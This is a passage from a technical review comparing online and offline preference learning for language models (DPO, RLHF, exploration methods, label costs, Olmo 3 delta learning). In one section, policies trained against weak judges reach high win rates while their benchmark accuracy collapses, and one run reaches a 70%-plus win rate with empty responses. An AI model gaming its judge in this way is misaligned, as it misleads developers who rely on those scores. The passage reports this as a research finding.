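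The online learner still has to find the response. If it labels only 50 pairs before its first update, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes the response, in which case it cannot learn anything about the response from that update.

### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to be at most $C$ for every response and every possible policy. A policy may put all its probability on any one response, so the reference has to give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. $C$ must therefore be at least the number of possible responses, which is enormous. Local coverage applies the limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

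Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. In their analysis, online training helps because new samples show where the policy has drifted, which lets the KL penalty reduce that drift. It adds no information about preferences, because the reward model learns from the same fixed comparisons as DPO.

Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, and the reference model never produces the third. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are each too low by just 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, each of these two responses then gets $e^{-0.1} \approx 90.5\%$ of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% of the total probability goes to the third. The KL divergence from the reference is now infinite, but this does not affect the DPO loss because the third response is not in the data. RLHF would sample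 the third response and incur the KL penalty. Real language models give every response some probability, so in practice the divergence would be large but finite.

Local coverage can also be a demanding condition. The proof sets the permitted KL divergence at $2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ is the largest reward the reward model can give. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20, which would allow a policy that always gives a response the reference policy produces once in 480 million samples. The proof also assumes that the learned reward is bounded, which Song and colleagues justify by the common practice of clipping or normalising rewards. DPO has no natural equivalent of this practice.

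### Adding unlabelled samples to DPO

The analysis suggests a fix, which Song and colleagues call hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). HyPO applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs, but at each step the policy also generates some new responses. These need no labels, because HyPO uses them only to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference, which it adds to the loss as a penalty.

On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and a KL divergence of 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B was 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. HyPO does not need a reward model, but it generates text during training, so it keeps only part of DPO's saving in compute. HyPO still did worse than PPO on the summaries. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage explains only part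 of the advantage of online methods, and suggest that the reward model may also generalise better.

Song and colleagues' strictest condition treats every response as unrelated to the others, but a real model can learn from one response about similar ones. They prove that when rewards depend on shared features, DPO can raise the probability of the best response even if it never appears in the data, provided the data cover the features well enough.

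### How the number of labels grows

Kim and colleagues use features of this kind to compare how quickly online and offline learners approach the ideal policy. They study linear softmax policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the response, and $\theta$ contains the feature weights, which are all that training has to find. Kim and colleagues assume that some set of weights gives the ideal policy, and that an exact oracle labels each pair with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model. Their coverage measure compares how much the features vary under the ideal policy and under the policy that supplies the data. $C$ is the worst value of this measure among policies whose weights are within a distance $R$ of the ideal weights.

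For the hardest problems of this kind, any learner limited to samples from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal weights. On-policy DPO, which draws a new batch from the current policy in each round, needs about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to overcome poor coverage. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, $C$ is multiplied by 100 for the limited learner and by 2.3 for on-policy DPO.

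The on-policy result has a further term that does not involve coverage. The total is the larger of $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, again leaving aside constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $R = 7$, the terms are:

| Target error $\varepsilon$ | Offline: $C/\varepsilon^2$ | On-policy, coverage term | On-policy, precision term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2,600 | 200 |
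| 0.1 | 100,000 | 4,200 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 6,600 | 490,000 |

At high precision, both approaches need four times as many labels to halve the error. With on-policy training, the part of the label count that grows with precision is no longer multiplied by $C$, so in this example it needs about a twentieth as many labels.

### Why coverage improves with each round

After the first batch, on-policy DPO has a rough estimate of the ideal weights. The updated policy is closer to the ideal one and covers it better, so the next batch is more informative and the next estimate is more accurate.

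In simplified form, the proof bounds the error after each round by

$$r_{k+1}^2 = a\, C(r_k)$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage at distance $r$ from the ideal weights, and $a$ is inversely proportional to the batch size. Coverage can never be worse than $e^{2r}$. The table takes this worst case, with a starting distance of 3 and $a = 0.01$:

| Round | Coverage of the policy supplying the batch | Error bound, on-policy | Error bound, same number of labels from the starting policy |
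|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Sampling from the starting policy would take about 265 batches to match the on-policy error after four.

The batch also has to be large enough. With batches a third of the size, $a$ would be 0.03 and the error bound after the first round would be 3.5. This is worse than the starting distance of 3, so the proof would guarantee no progress. Kim and colleagues put the minimum batch size at roughly $C$ comparisons, and an offline learner needs at least that many too.

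Kim and colleagues prove that, if coverage improves quickly enough, a large first batch followed by shrinking batches and a large final one can reach the same error with fewer labels in total. They suggest that online training may benefit from more samples early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

Their experiments fit this account but do not test the predicted numbers. On AlpacaEval, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes over fixed data reached 41.3%. The on-policy runs received new labels in each round, so the two approaches used different numbers of labels.

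### Choosing the responses in advance

Good coverage can also come from a sampling distribution designed to provide it. The best way to estimate the slope of a straight line is to take half the measurements at each end of the range, because measurements close together give a less precise estimate. Kim and colleagues apply the same idea, known as G-optimal design, to responses. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution constructed to keep the uncertainty low for every possible response.

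This hybrid sampler converges in two rounds and needs on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, regardless of coverage. The designed distribution never changes, so developers could collect its half of the data before training. A well-chosen fixed dataset can therefore replace much of the repeated sampling that the theory otherwise requires.

To construct the distribution, the method currently solves a separate optimisation problem over the possible responses to each prompt, which is impractical for language. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the method can avoid solving one for every prompt.

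### Different rates for different errors

Another set of results appears to contradict the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate for offline learning. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that an offline learner needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons if its data cover a single policy, the reference. Their method is greedy, meaning it fits a reward function to the comparisons and adopts the best policy for that function, without allowing for uncertainty.

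The two results measure error differently. Kim and colleagues' $\varepsilon$ is a distance between weights, while Wu and colleagues' is a shortfall in the KL-penalised objective $J$. Substituting the formula for the best policy into the objective gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Near the ideal policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between the weights. A distance of 0.1 therefore gives a shortfall of roughly 0.01, so $1/\text{distance}^2$ and $1/\text{shortfall}$ are both about 100. Kim and colleagues' lower bound for offline learning has the same rate, $C/n$, when they measure error by KL divergence.

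Wu and colleagues also study greedy sampling online. In each round, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference. They prove that regret, the sum of the shortfalls over all $T$ rounds, grows only as $\log T$. A shortfall of about $1/t$ after $t$ rounds would produce this growth, so the result is consistent with the offline rate.

These results still depend on coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal policy can make a response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. This limit is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The online bound includes it as a factor, and the offline bound contains its square. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, greedy sampling did nearly as well as methods that explore deliberately, but the simulations used $\beta = 1$ and six possible responses, so coverage could hardly be a problem.

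The logarithmic rate also depends on a strong enough KL penalty. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that chooses among $K$ options over $T$ rounds and sees a noisy reward for each choice. Regret grows roughly logarithmically when $\beta$ is above $\sqrt{K/T}$, and as $\sqrt{KT}$ when it is below. With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is $\beta = 0.1$. Their learner receives rewards instead of comparisons and adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the threshold does not carry over directly to greedy preference learning.

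### Looking for rare responses on purpose

Ordinary online DPO discovers a response only if the policy samples it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and show that it can fail on a problem with two responses, where the reference almost never gives the better one. With constant probability, online DPO makes no useful progress for the first $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$ but only six at $\beta = 0.05$. Passive exploration becomes a serious problem when the penalty is weak enough to justify a very large change from the reference.

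Their method, XPO, compares a response from the policy with one from the reference, and adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

The $\tilde y_i$ are the responses sampled from the reference. Minimising this term makes them less likely and moves probability towards other responses. This is a form of optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were good. If the option is good, the policy earns a high reward, and if not, the resulting label corrects the mistake.

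The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on the best coverage any data distribution could provide, rather than on the reference's coverage. In the two-response problem, sampling both responses equally often would give a coverage of 2 at worst, however rarely the reference produces the better one.

XPO's measured gains over iterative DPO are small. After three rounds of training, a Llama 3 8B model scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval with XPO and 27.3 with iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 27.2 with XPO and 24.9 with iterative DPO. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these scores by 3 to 4 points.

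XPO's error bound also contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. If people prefer one response to another 99.9% of the time, the rewards differ by 6.9 and this factor is about a million. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an algorithm whose bound doesn't contain this factor, although Xie and colleagues had thought such a factor might be unavoidable.

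An exploration bonus can also lead to uninformative comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good response and two equally bad ones. An earlier method, VPO, can favour the two bad responses because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one. It draws both responses in each pair from the same policy, so it mostly compares the bad ones with each other and never resolves that uncertainty. XPO avoids this by always sampling one response from the reference policy, but if that policy mostly gives poor responses, the new response nearly always wins and the label gives little information about which new responses are best. Li and Yan instead compare responses from the current policy with responses from the previous one, so the responses used for comparison improve as the policy does.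 They prove that this method avoids exponential dependence on any of the problem's parameters, but the proof covers only a finite set of responses with no prompts.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases the bonus on the comparisons collected so far. The method represents each pair of responses by the difference between their features, which come from a frozen copy of the language model. It gives a larger bonus to differences that past pairs have covered poorly. In a simple version, the bonus for a particular difference starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after 99 comparisons with that difference. The paper reports better results than earlier methods across several benchmarks.

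Developers may also have old comparisons they can use. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add a sample of these to each round of XPO-style exploration and prove that this can require fewer new labels than exploration alone. Their method has the same full name as HyPO, but HyPO collects no new labels.

### Fewer labels, but not less sampling

Exploration can reduce the number of labels without reducing the number of responses a model has to generate. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two separately. They describe coverage informally as the number of responses one must draw from the reference model before a good one appears by chance. A learner can need far fewer labels than this, but in the worst case every algorithm of the type they study must draw roughly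 that many responses, up to a limit of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$.

To find the response that appears once in 1,000 samples, a learner would still have to generate about 1,000 responses, even if it requested labels for only a few. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, an algorithm that uses extra samples from the reference model to find informative responses and requests labels only for those. They also prove that changing the training loss, as XPO does, cannot by itself make an algorithm efficient in both labels and computation.

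Plain on-policy sampling should therefore be enough when the starting model produces good responses often enough for some to appear in a first batch of practical size. Deliberate exploration can help more when labels are expensive and good responses are very rare, as with a proof that requires a new idea. If the model would need billions of samples to produce one good response, the search will take a lot of computation even with exploration.

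### Where real training departs from the theory

The constants in these bounds are too large for planning a dataset. Under Kim and colleagues' bound, a policy with 100 features, $R = 7$ and $\beta = 0.1$ would need a first batch of more than 30 million times $C$, even in the most favourable case. The bounds are useful for showing how the requirement grows. The next section covers measured savings in labels.

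In practice, the oracle is a reward model or a judge. Kim and colleagues point out that on-policy DPO then converges to the oracle's preferences, including its mistakes. More rounds reduce the error from limited sampling but cannot correct a biased oracle. Real preferences also may not follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a neural network's features change during training, while the theory treats them as fixed.

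Batch sizes also differ greatly between the theory and the experiments. The on-policy theory assumes that each round collects at least $C$ comparisons and then minimises the loss completely. Guo and colleagues updated their policy after every 128 pairs, and Lanchantin and colleagues after every 32 prompts in their chat experiments. Batches this small will usually miss a response that appears once in 1,000 samples. Many small updates may together have the same effect as a large one, but the theorem does not cover this case.

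Minimising the loss completely also makes the order of the pairs irrelevant. The theory therefore cannot explain the drop in performance that Tang and colleagues usually saw when they shuffled the online pairs. An explanation would have to describe how the policy changes during training, as well as the policy that minimises the loss.

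## Can online learning reduce the number of labels needed in practice?

Online learning can reduce the number of labels needed in simulation. Researchers at Google DeepMind matched the result of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000 by collecting labels during training and choosing which pairs to label. However, in a study of online DPO on smaller models, a different selection rule did no better overall than picking pairs at random. Neither study collected new labels from people.

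### Labels, responses and computing time

"Sample efficiency" can refer to the number of labels collected, the number of responses generated or the computing time. Reducing one of these can increase another.

Human and AI labels differ most in price. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at $1 to more than $10, and that of an AI label at less than one cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that a human label costs $1.30.

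Suppose an offline method needs 20,000 labelled pairs, with two responses in each. An online method reaches the same quality with 5,000 labels, but generates 16 responses per prompt and picks two of them to label. If each response costs half a cent to generate, the budgets are:

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Responses generated | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Total in dollars, with labels at 1.30 | 26,200 | 6,900 |
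| Total in dollars, with labels at 0.01 | 400 | 450 |

The online method is much cheaper with human labels and slightly more expensive with AI labels. The two methods cost the same when a label costs about 1.3 cents.

The table leaves out the time spent scoring candidates and waiting for labels. If annotators label 64 pairs at a time, the online method needs 79 rounds. At an hour per round, the waiting would add up to more than three days.

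Buying cheaper labels may also be better than buying fewer. *Human or Synthetic?* compares human and synthetic preference data at equal cost, and synthetic data gave better results at small budgets. At larger budgets, human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarisation.

### Updating the reward model as labels arrive

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one label per prompt. The labels came from a simulator: a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored the two responses to each prompt, converted the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled a choice from it, so the lower-scoring response sometimes won.

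They compared four methods:

- **Offline RLHF** collects all its labels on the starting model's responses, trains a reward model on them, and then optimises the policy.
- **Periodic RLHF** collects 25,600 labels at a time, using responses from the latest policy, and retrains both models from scratch on all the labels so far.
- **Online RLHF** updates both models after every 64 labels, and picks the pairs to label at random.
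- **Information-directed exploration** also updates every 64 labels, but picks the pairs that the reward model is most uncertain about.

In "offline RLHF", only the labels are offline, since the policy still trains on new responses. The experiment therefore measures the value of fresh labels, and its baseline is not offline DPO.

With exploration, one cycle works as follows:

1. Sample 16 responses to each of 64 prompts from the current policy.
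2. Choose one pair per prompt and ask the simulator for a label.
3. Update the reward model on the 64 new labels.
4. Update the policy on the labelled pairs, and on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of each set of 16.
5. Sample 16 responses to each of 64 more prompts, pair them using the reward model's scores alone, and update the policy again.

Most of the policy's training pairs therefore need no label of their own. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. This improved on offline RLHF, but they could not make it competitive with their online method.

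The policy update raises or lowers the log-probability of a response $y$ according to how likely the reward model thinks it is to beat the other response, $y'$:

$$\text{signal} = P(y \text{ beats } y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights. Asghari and colleagues call the small constant $\varepsilon$ an affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of beating $y'$, the signals without the nudge are +0.2 for $y$ and −0.2 for $y'$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so the update raises good responses more strongly than it lowers bad ones. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but gave worse results than adding the nudge.

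### Choosing pairs the reward model is unsure about

A predicted win probability of 50% can mean that two responses are equally good, or that the reward model has too little data to predict which is better. A label is likely to add much information only in the second case.

To separate the two cases, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model, each making its own prediction. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the labels. The random parts make the predictions differ until there are enough labels to bring them together. The networks add well under 5% to the parameter count.

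For each prompt, the method considers all 120 pairs of the 16 responses and labels the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the 100 networks. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16.

The task in one prompt was to decide whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, while the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

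### Measured and projected savings

Exploration reached the same measured win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels as offline RLHF did with 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also beat offline RLHF, but by a smaller margin.

Periodic RLHF produced its first new policy only after 25,600 labels. At 20,000 labels it was still the same as offline RLHF, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether a few earlier updates would have produced much of the gain. Lanchantin and colleagues found that occasional updates were usually enough when the aim was to refresh the responses.

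Exploration generates about 32 responses per label, compared with four for offline RLHF. To reach the same win rate, exploration needed about 640,000 responses and offline RLHF about 800,000. The tenfold saving in labels offset the extra responses per label, but a fivefold saving would not have.

Asghari and colleagues also project that exploration with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion, a thousandfold saving. They fitted this curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

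$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. With only 200,000 training prompts, the projection for offline RLHF extends 5,000 times beyond the data and is very sensitive to $b$. For the saving in labels to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If $b$ were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold.

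The same simulator supplied the labels and scored the final responses, on 1,000 new prompts. The measured saving in labels therefore applies to this simulator's preferences and could differ with human annotators.

### Random selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower question of whether choosing which pairs to label helps once DPO is already online. It compared active and random selection with the same number of labels, using four models of up to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples from each dataset. The datasets covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions (UltraFeedback), and the judges ranged from a small DeBERTa reward model to GPT-5.

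Their active method chooses prompts for which the policy's responses have high entropy, then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward.

This gave no consistent gain in win rate. Across the 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17. In the one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it won with all three versions of GPT-5 as the judge. A selection of the results, averaged over three runs, shows how much they varied. Win rates are in per cent, and the accuracy columns give the change in points on seven standard benchmarks:

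| Model, dataset and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback, Skywork | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.63 | −9.40 |
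| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Each cycle of generating, selecting and updating took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, so a hundred cycles would take about five hours instead of 15 minutes.

Human labels cost much more than this computing time. If a GPU costs 3 dollars an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, so the method would save money if it avoided even one human label per cycle. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes another selection method, makes the same general point about the cost of annotation. Oh and colleagues' selection method did not reliably improve the win rate, which is a stronger argument against it than the extra computing time.

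### High win rates from failing models

Active selection helped most clearly by preventing collapse in Gemma-2B on the harmlessness data. With random selection and the Beaver or DeBERTa judge, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 to 12 points on average, while with active selection it barely changed. The falls varied widely between runs. For Beaver, a fall of 28 points in one run and no change in the other two would produce roughly the mean and spread that Oh and colleagues report.

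However, active selection did not protect models in every setting. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method. With the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only under active selection.

The win rate often did not reflect the damage. On harmlessness, some policies trained with the weak DeBERTa judge had win rates above 90% even though their benchmark accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points. One of the Llama models trained with this judge answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

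In a Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 by step 300. From step 500, all 16 responses that Oh and colleagues sampled were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. The run would have looked like a success on a label-efficiency curve based only on this judge.

### Why the results differ

The two results differ partly because their baselines differ. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold reduction in labels against offline RLHF, so it includes the benefit of collecting labels online as well as that of choosing which ones to collect. Oh and colleagues' baseline was already online, which left less room for improvement.

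Experiments with DEPO, the exploration bonus based on past comparisons, also show a modest gain over an online baseline. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds, using labels from a reward model. DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for online DPO. On prompts similar to the training data, DEPO's win rate was 68.9% after two rounds and 74.1% after three, while online DPO reached 72.5% after three.

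These figures allow a rough estimate of how many labels DEPO saves, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure. If each round used the same number of labels and the win rate rose steadily within a round, DEPO would have matched online DPO's final result with about 10% fewer labels. The same calculation gives about 16% on AlpacaEval prompts, with the training reward model as the judge. DEPO also helped on programming problems, where test programs supplied the labels. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 18.8% of the medium-difficulty problems with DEPO and 14.5% with online DPO.

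The baseline cannot be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues' exploration also beat their online method with randomly chosen pairs. The two studies measured uncertainty differently. High entropy means the policy could write many different responses, but these may all be equally good. A large difference in implicit reward means the policy already strongly favours one of two responses. If the judge picks the same one, the label changes the policy little, because DPO's updates shrink as that difference grows.

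Even a better measure of uncertainty may not help DPO. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble similar to Asghari and colleagues' to choose pairs of responses from 30 language models. They had a large language model label the pairs, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. Choosing the most uncertain pairs raised the trained model's average score on four benchmarks by 1.6 points, while choosing random pairs raised it by 4.6. Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality raised it by 12.0 to 12.7 points.

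When Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model on the most uncertain pairs, it scored about as well as one trained on random pairs. In a much smaller test, reported in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) found that active selection raised a reward model's accuracy from 56.1% to 59.7% with 1,400 labels. They did not test the resulting policy.

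This may explain why exploration worked for Asghari and colleagues. Their method uses uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then uses that model to find pairs with a large difference in quality for training the policy. DPO has to use the same labelled pair for both purposes.

Large differences in quality are also easier to find among responses from 30 models than among responses from one policy. Melikidze and colleagues got much worse results with only the 15 largest models, but ten models of very different sizes worked nearly as well as all 30. With all 30, they needed only 5,000 to 10,000 labels to do better than with 60,000 random pairs. But 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts is 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs need only 120,000.

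For DPO, the highest average score came from a method that needs no labels. It always ranks a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model above one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The method worked less well with other losses, and gave much worse reward models than random pairs did.

The two main studies used models of similar size, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, so model size is unlikely to explain their disagreement. The number of labels could matter more. Oh and colleagues used about 10,000 per run, while Asghari and colleagues collected up to 200,000 and expect the advantage of exploration to grow as labels are added. Asghari and colleagues' simulator was also much larger than the policy, which may have made it harder to exploit than the DeBERTa judge. However, they did not use separate benchmarks to check whether the policy had lost abilities.

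## When is a fixed dataset enough?

A fixed dataset can match or beat fresh samples when it contains better responses than the model can generate. This is most likely with weak models and early in training. Fixed data can also be more practical when new samples are slow or expensive to generate, as with agents that search the web. How well fixed data works depends on which models wrote the responses and how developers pair them.

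### The model's own responses or someone else's

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three language models with DPO on two kinds of pairs. The static pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a variety of other models. For the on-policy pairs, each model wrote two responses of its own to the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in per cent after one or two rounds of training:

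| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Each model generated its on-policy responses before the round began, so none of these runs was fully online. The runs differ in where their data came from, not in how often it was refreshed within a round.

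Llama, which had already been through RLHF, gained more from its own responses than from the static pairs in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, gained 12.7 points from the static pairs and 5.6 from its own responses. After training on the static pairs, it gained 12.5 points from its own responses but only 3.0 from more static training. Phi-2 did slightly better with static pairs throughout, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

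Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model rarely generates good responses, so pairs of its own responses mostly compare one poor answer with another. It needs varied responses from other sources to learn what the judge prefers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model has learned these preferences and needs high-quality responses to improve further.

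They tested the account by training Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 preferred these responses to the chosen responses in the static dataset 59% of the time, but the two responses in each pair were more alike than in the static dataset. Training on these pairs after SFT improved Zephyr by 5.4 points, about as much as training on its own responses. Training on them after the static dataset improved it by 8.6 points, far more than another round on the static data. Responses from another model can therefore have much the same effect as the model's own.

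The evidence that diversity matters in the first stage is weaker. Sun and colleagues measure diversity by how much the two responses' log-probabilities differ, which can also reflect how much their lengths differ. The second static round also appears to have reused the pairs from the first, so a smaller gain would not be surprising at any stage.

### A test to run before training

To decide which data to use, Sun and colleagues take two responses from the model and two from the dataset for each of 2,000 prompts. The judge compares each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's. If the model wins more than half of the comparisons, they recommend training on its own responses, and otherwise on the static pairs. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of training.

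The theory behind it uses an ideal distribution in which each response's log-probability is its Bradley-Terry score. The aim is to determine whether the model or the source of the dataset ranks responses more like this distribution. If each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's, a simple win rate is enough to decide. The models gave their own responses the higher probability in 84% to 97% of comparisons. Sun and colleagues could not check this for the dataset's source, because no single model wrote the dataset.

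In the test before the first round, win rates were 62% for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test's recommendation was right for all three. Across five models and two losses, the test identified the better data in 22 of 24 cases, though the two options differed by less than a point in many of them.

One of the two misses was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. PairRM gave its responses a win rate of 58% against the chosen static ones, but training on static pairs then helped more. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was only 46%. GPT-4 also judged the final benchmark, so the miss may reflect a difference between the two judges. In the other miss, Llama's score fell from 28.9 to 12.7 under a different loss, SLiC-HF, which a comparison of starting responses could hardly have predicted.

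The test makes predictions, since it needs only the model from before training, but the two stages mostly redescribe the results. The calculation includes no measure of diversity, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be in one stage for one dataset and, at the same time, in the other stage for another. A simpler reading is that developers should train on whichever source the judge prefers. This fits the Apertus 1.5 results, where pairs containing responses from much larger models raised the AlpacaEval score more than online training did. It also fits the theory of coverage, because a model cannot learn from good responses that it almost never samples.

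### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Better responses do not always make better training examples. Olmo 3 Think is an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Further SFT on reasoning from Qwen 3 32B made the model worse, even though Qwen 3 32B scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on several benchmarks. The same responses became useful when paired with much worse ones.

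This approach is called delta learning, after Geng and colleagues' 2025 hypothesis that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is worth imitating. Suppose a model writes answers of quality 6 on some scale, and the answers in a training pair have quality 5 and 2. SFT on the better answer pulls the model down towards 5. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and the model improves if whatever makes a 5 better than a 2 also makes a 7 better than a 6.

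The recipe needs no judge because, for each of about 200,000 prompts, Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers filtered the chosen responses but kept flawed rejected ones, since errors in them may sharpen the contrast. Olmo wrote none of the responses, so the data were entirely off-policy. The developers chose this approach partly because few open reasoning models were available to supply a more varied pool.

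The 32-billion-parameter model then went through reinforcement learning (RL), which the developers later extended to produce Olmo 3.1:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
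| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO improved reasoning and programming but made the model worse at following instructions. RL with verifiers for such instructions more than reversed that loss. The AlpacaEval score rose after SFT but was back at its SFT level after the longer RL run. The developers also found that RL improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. An offline stage can therefore be worth keeping because it gives RL a better starting point.

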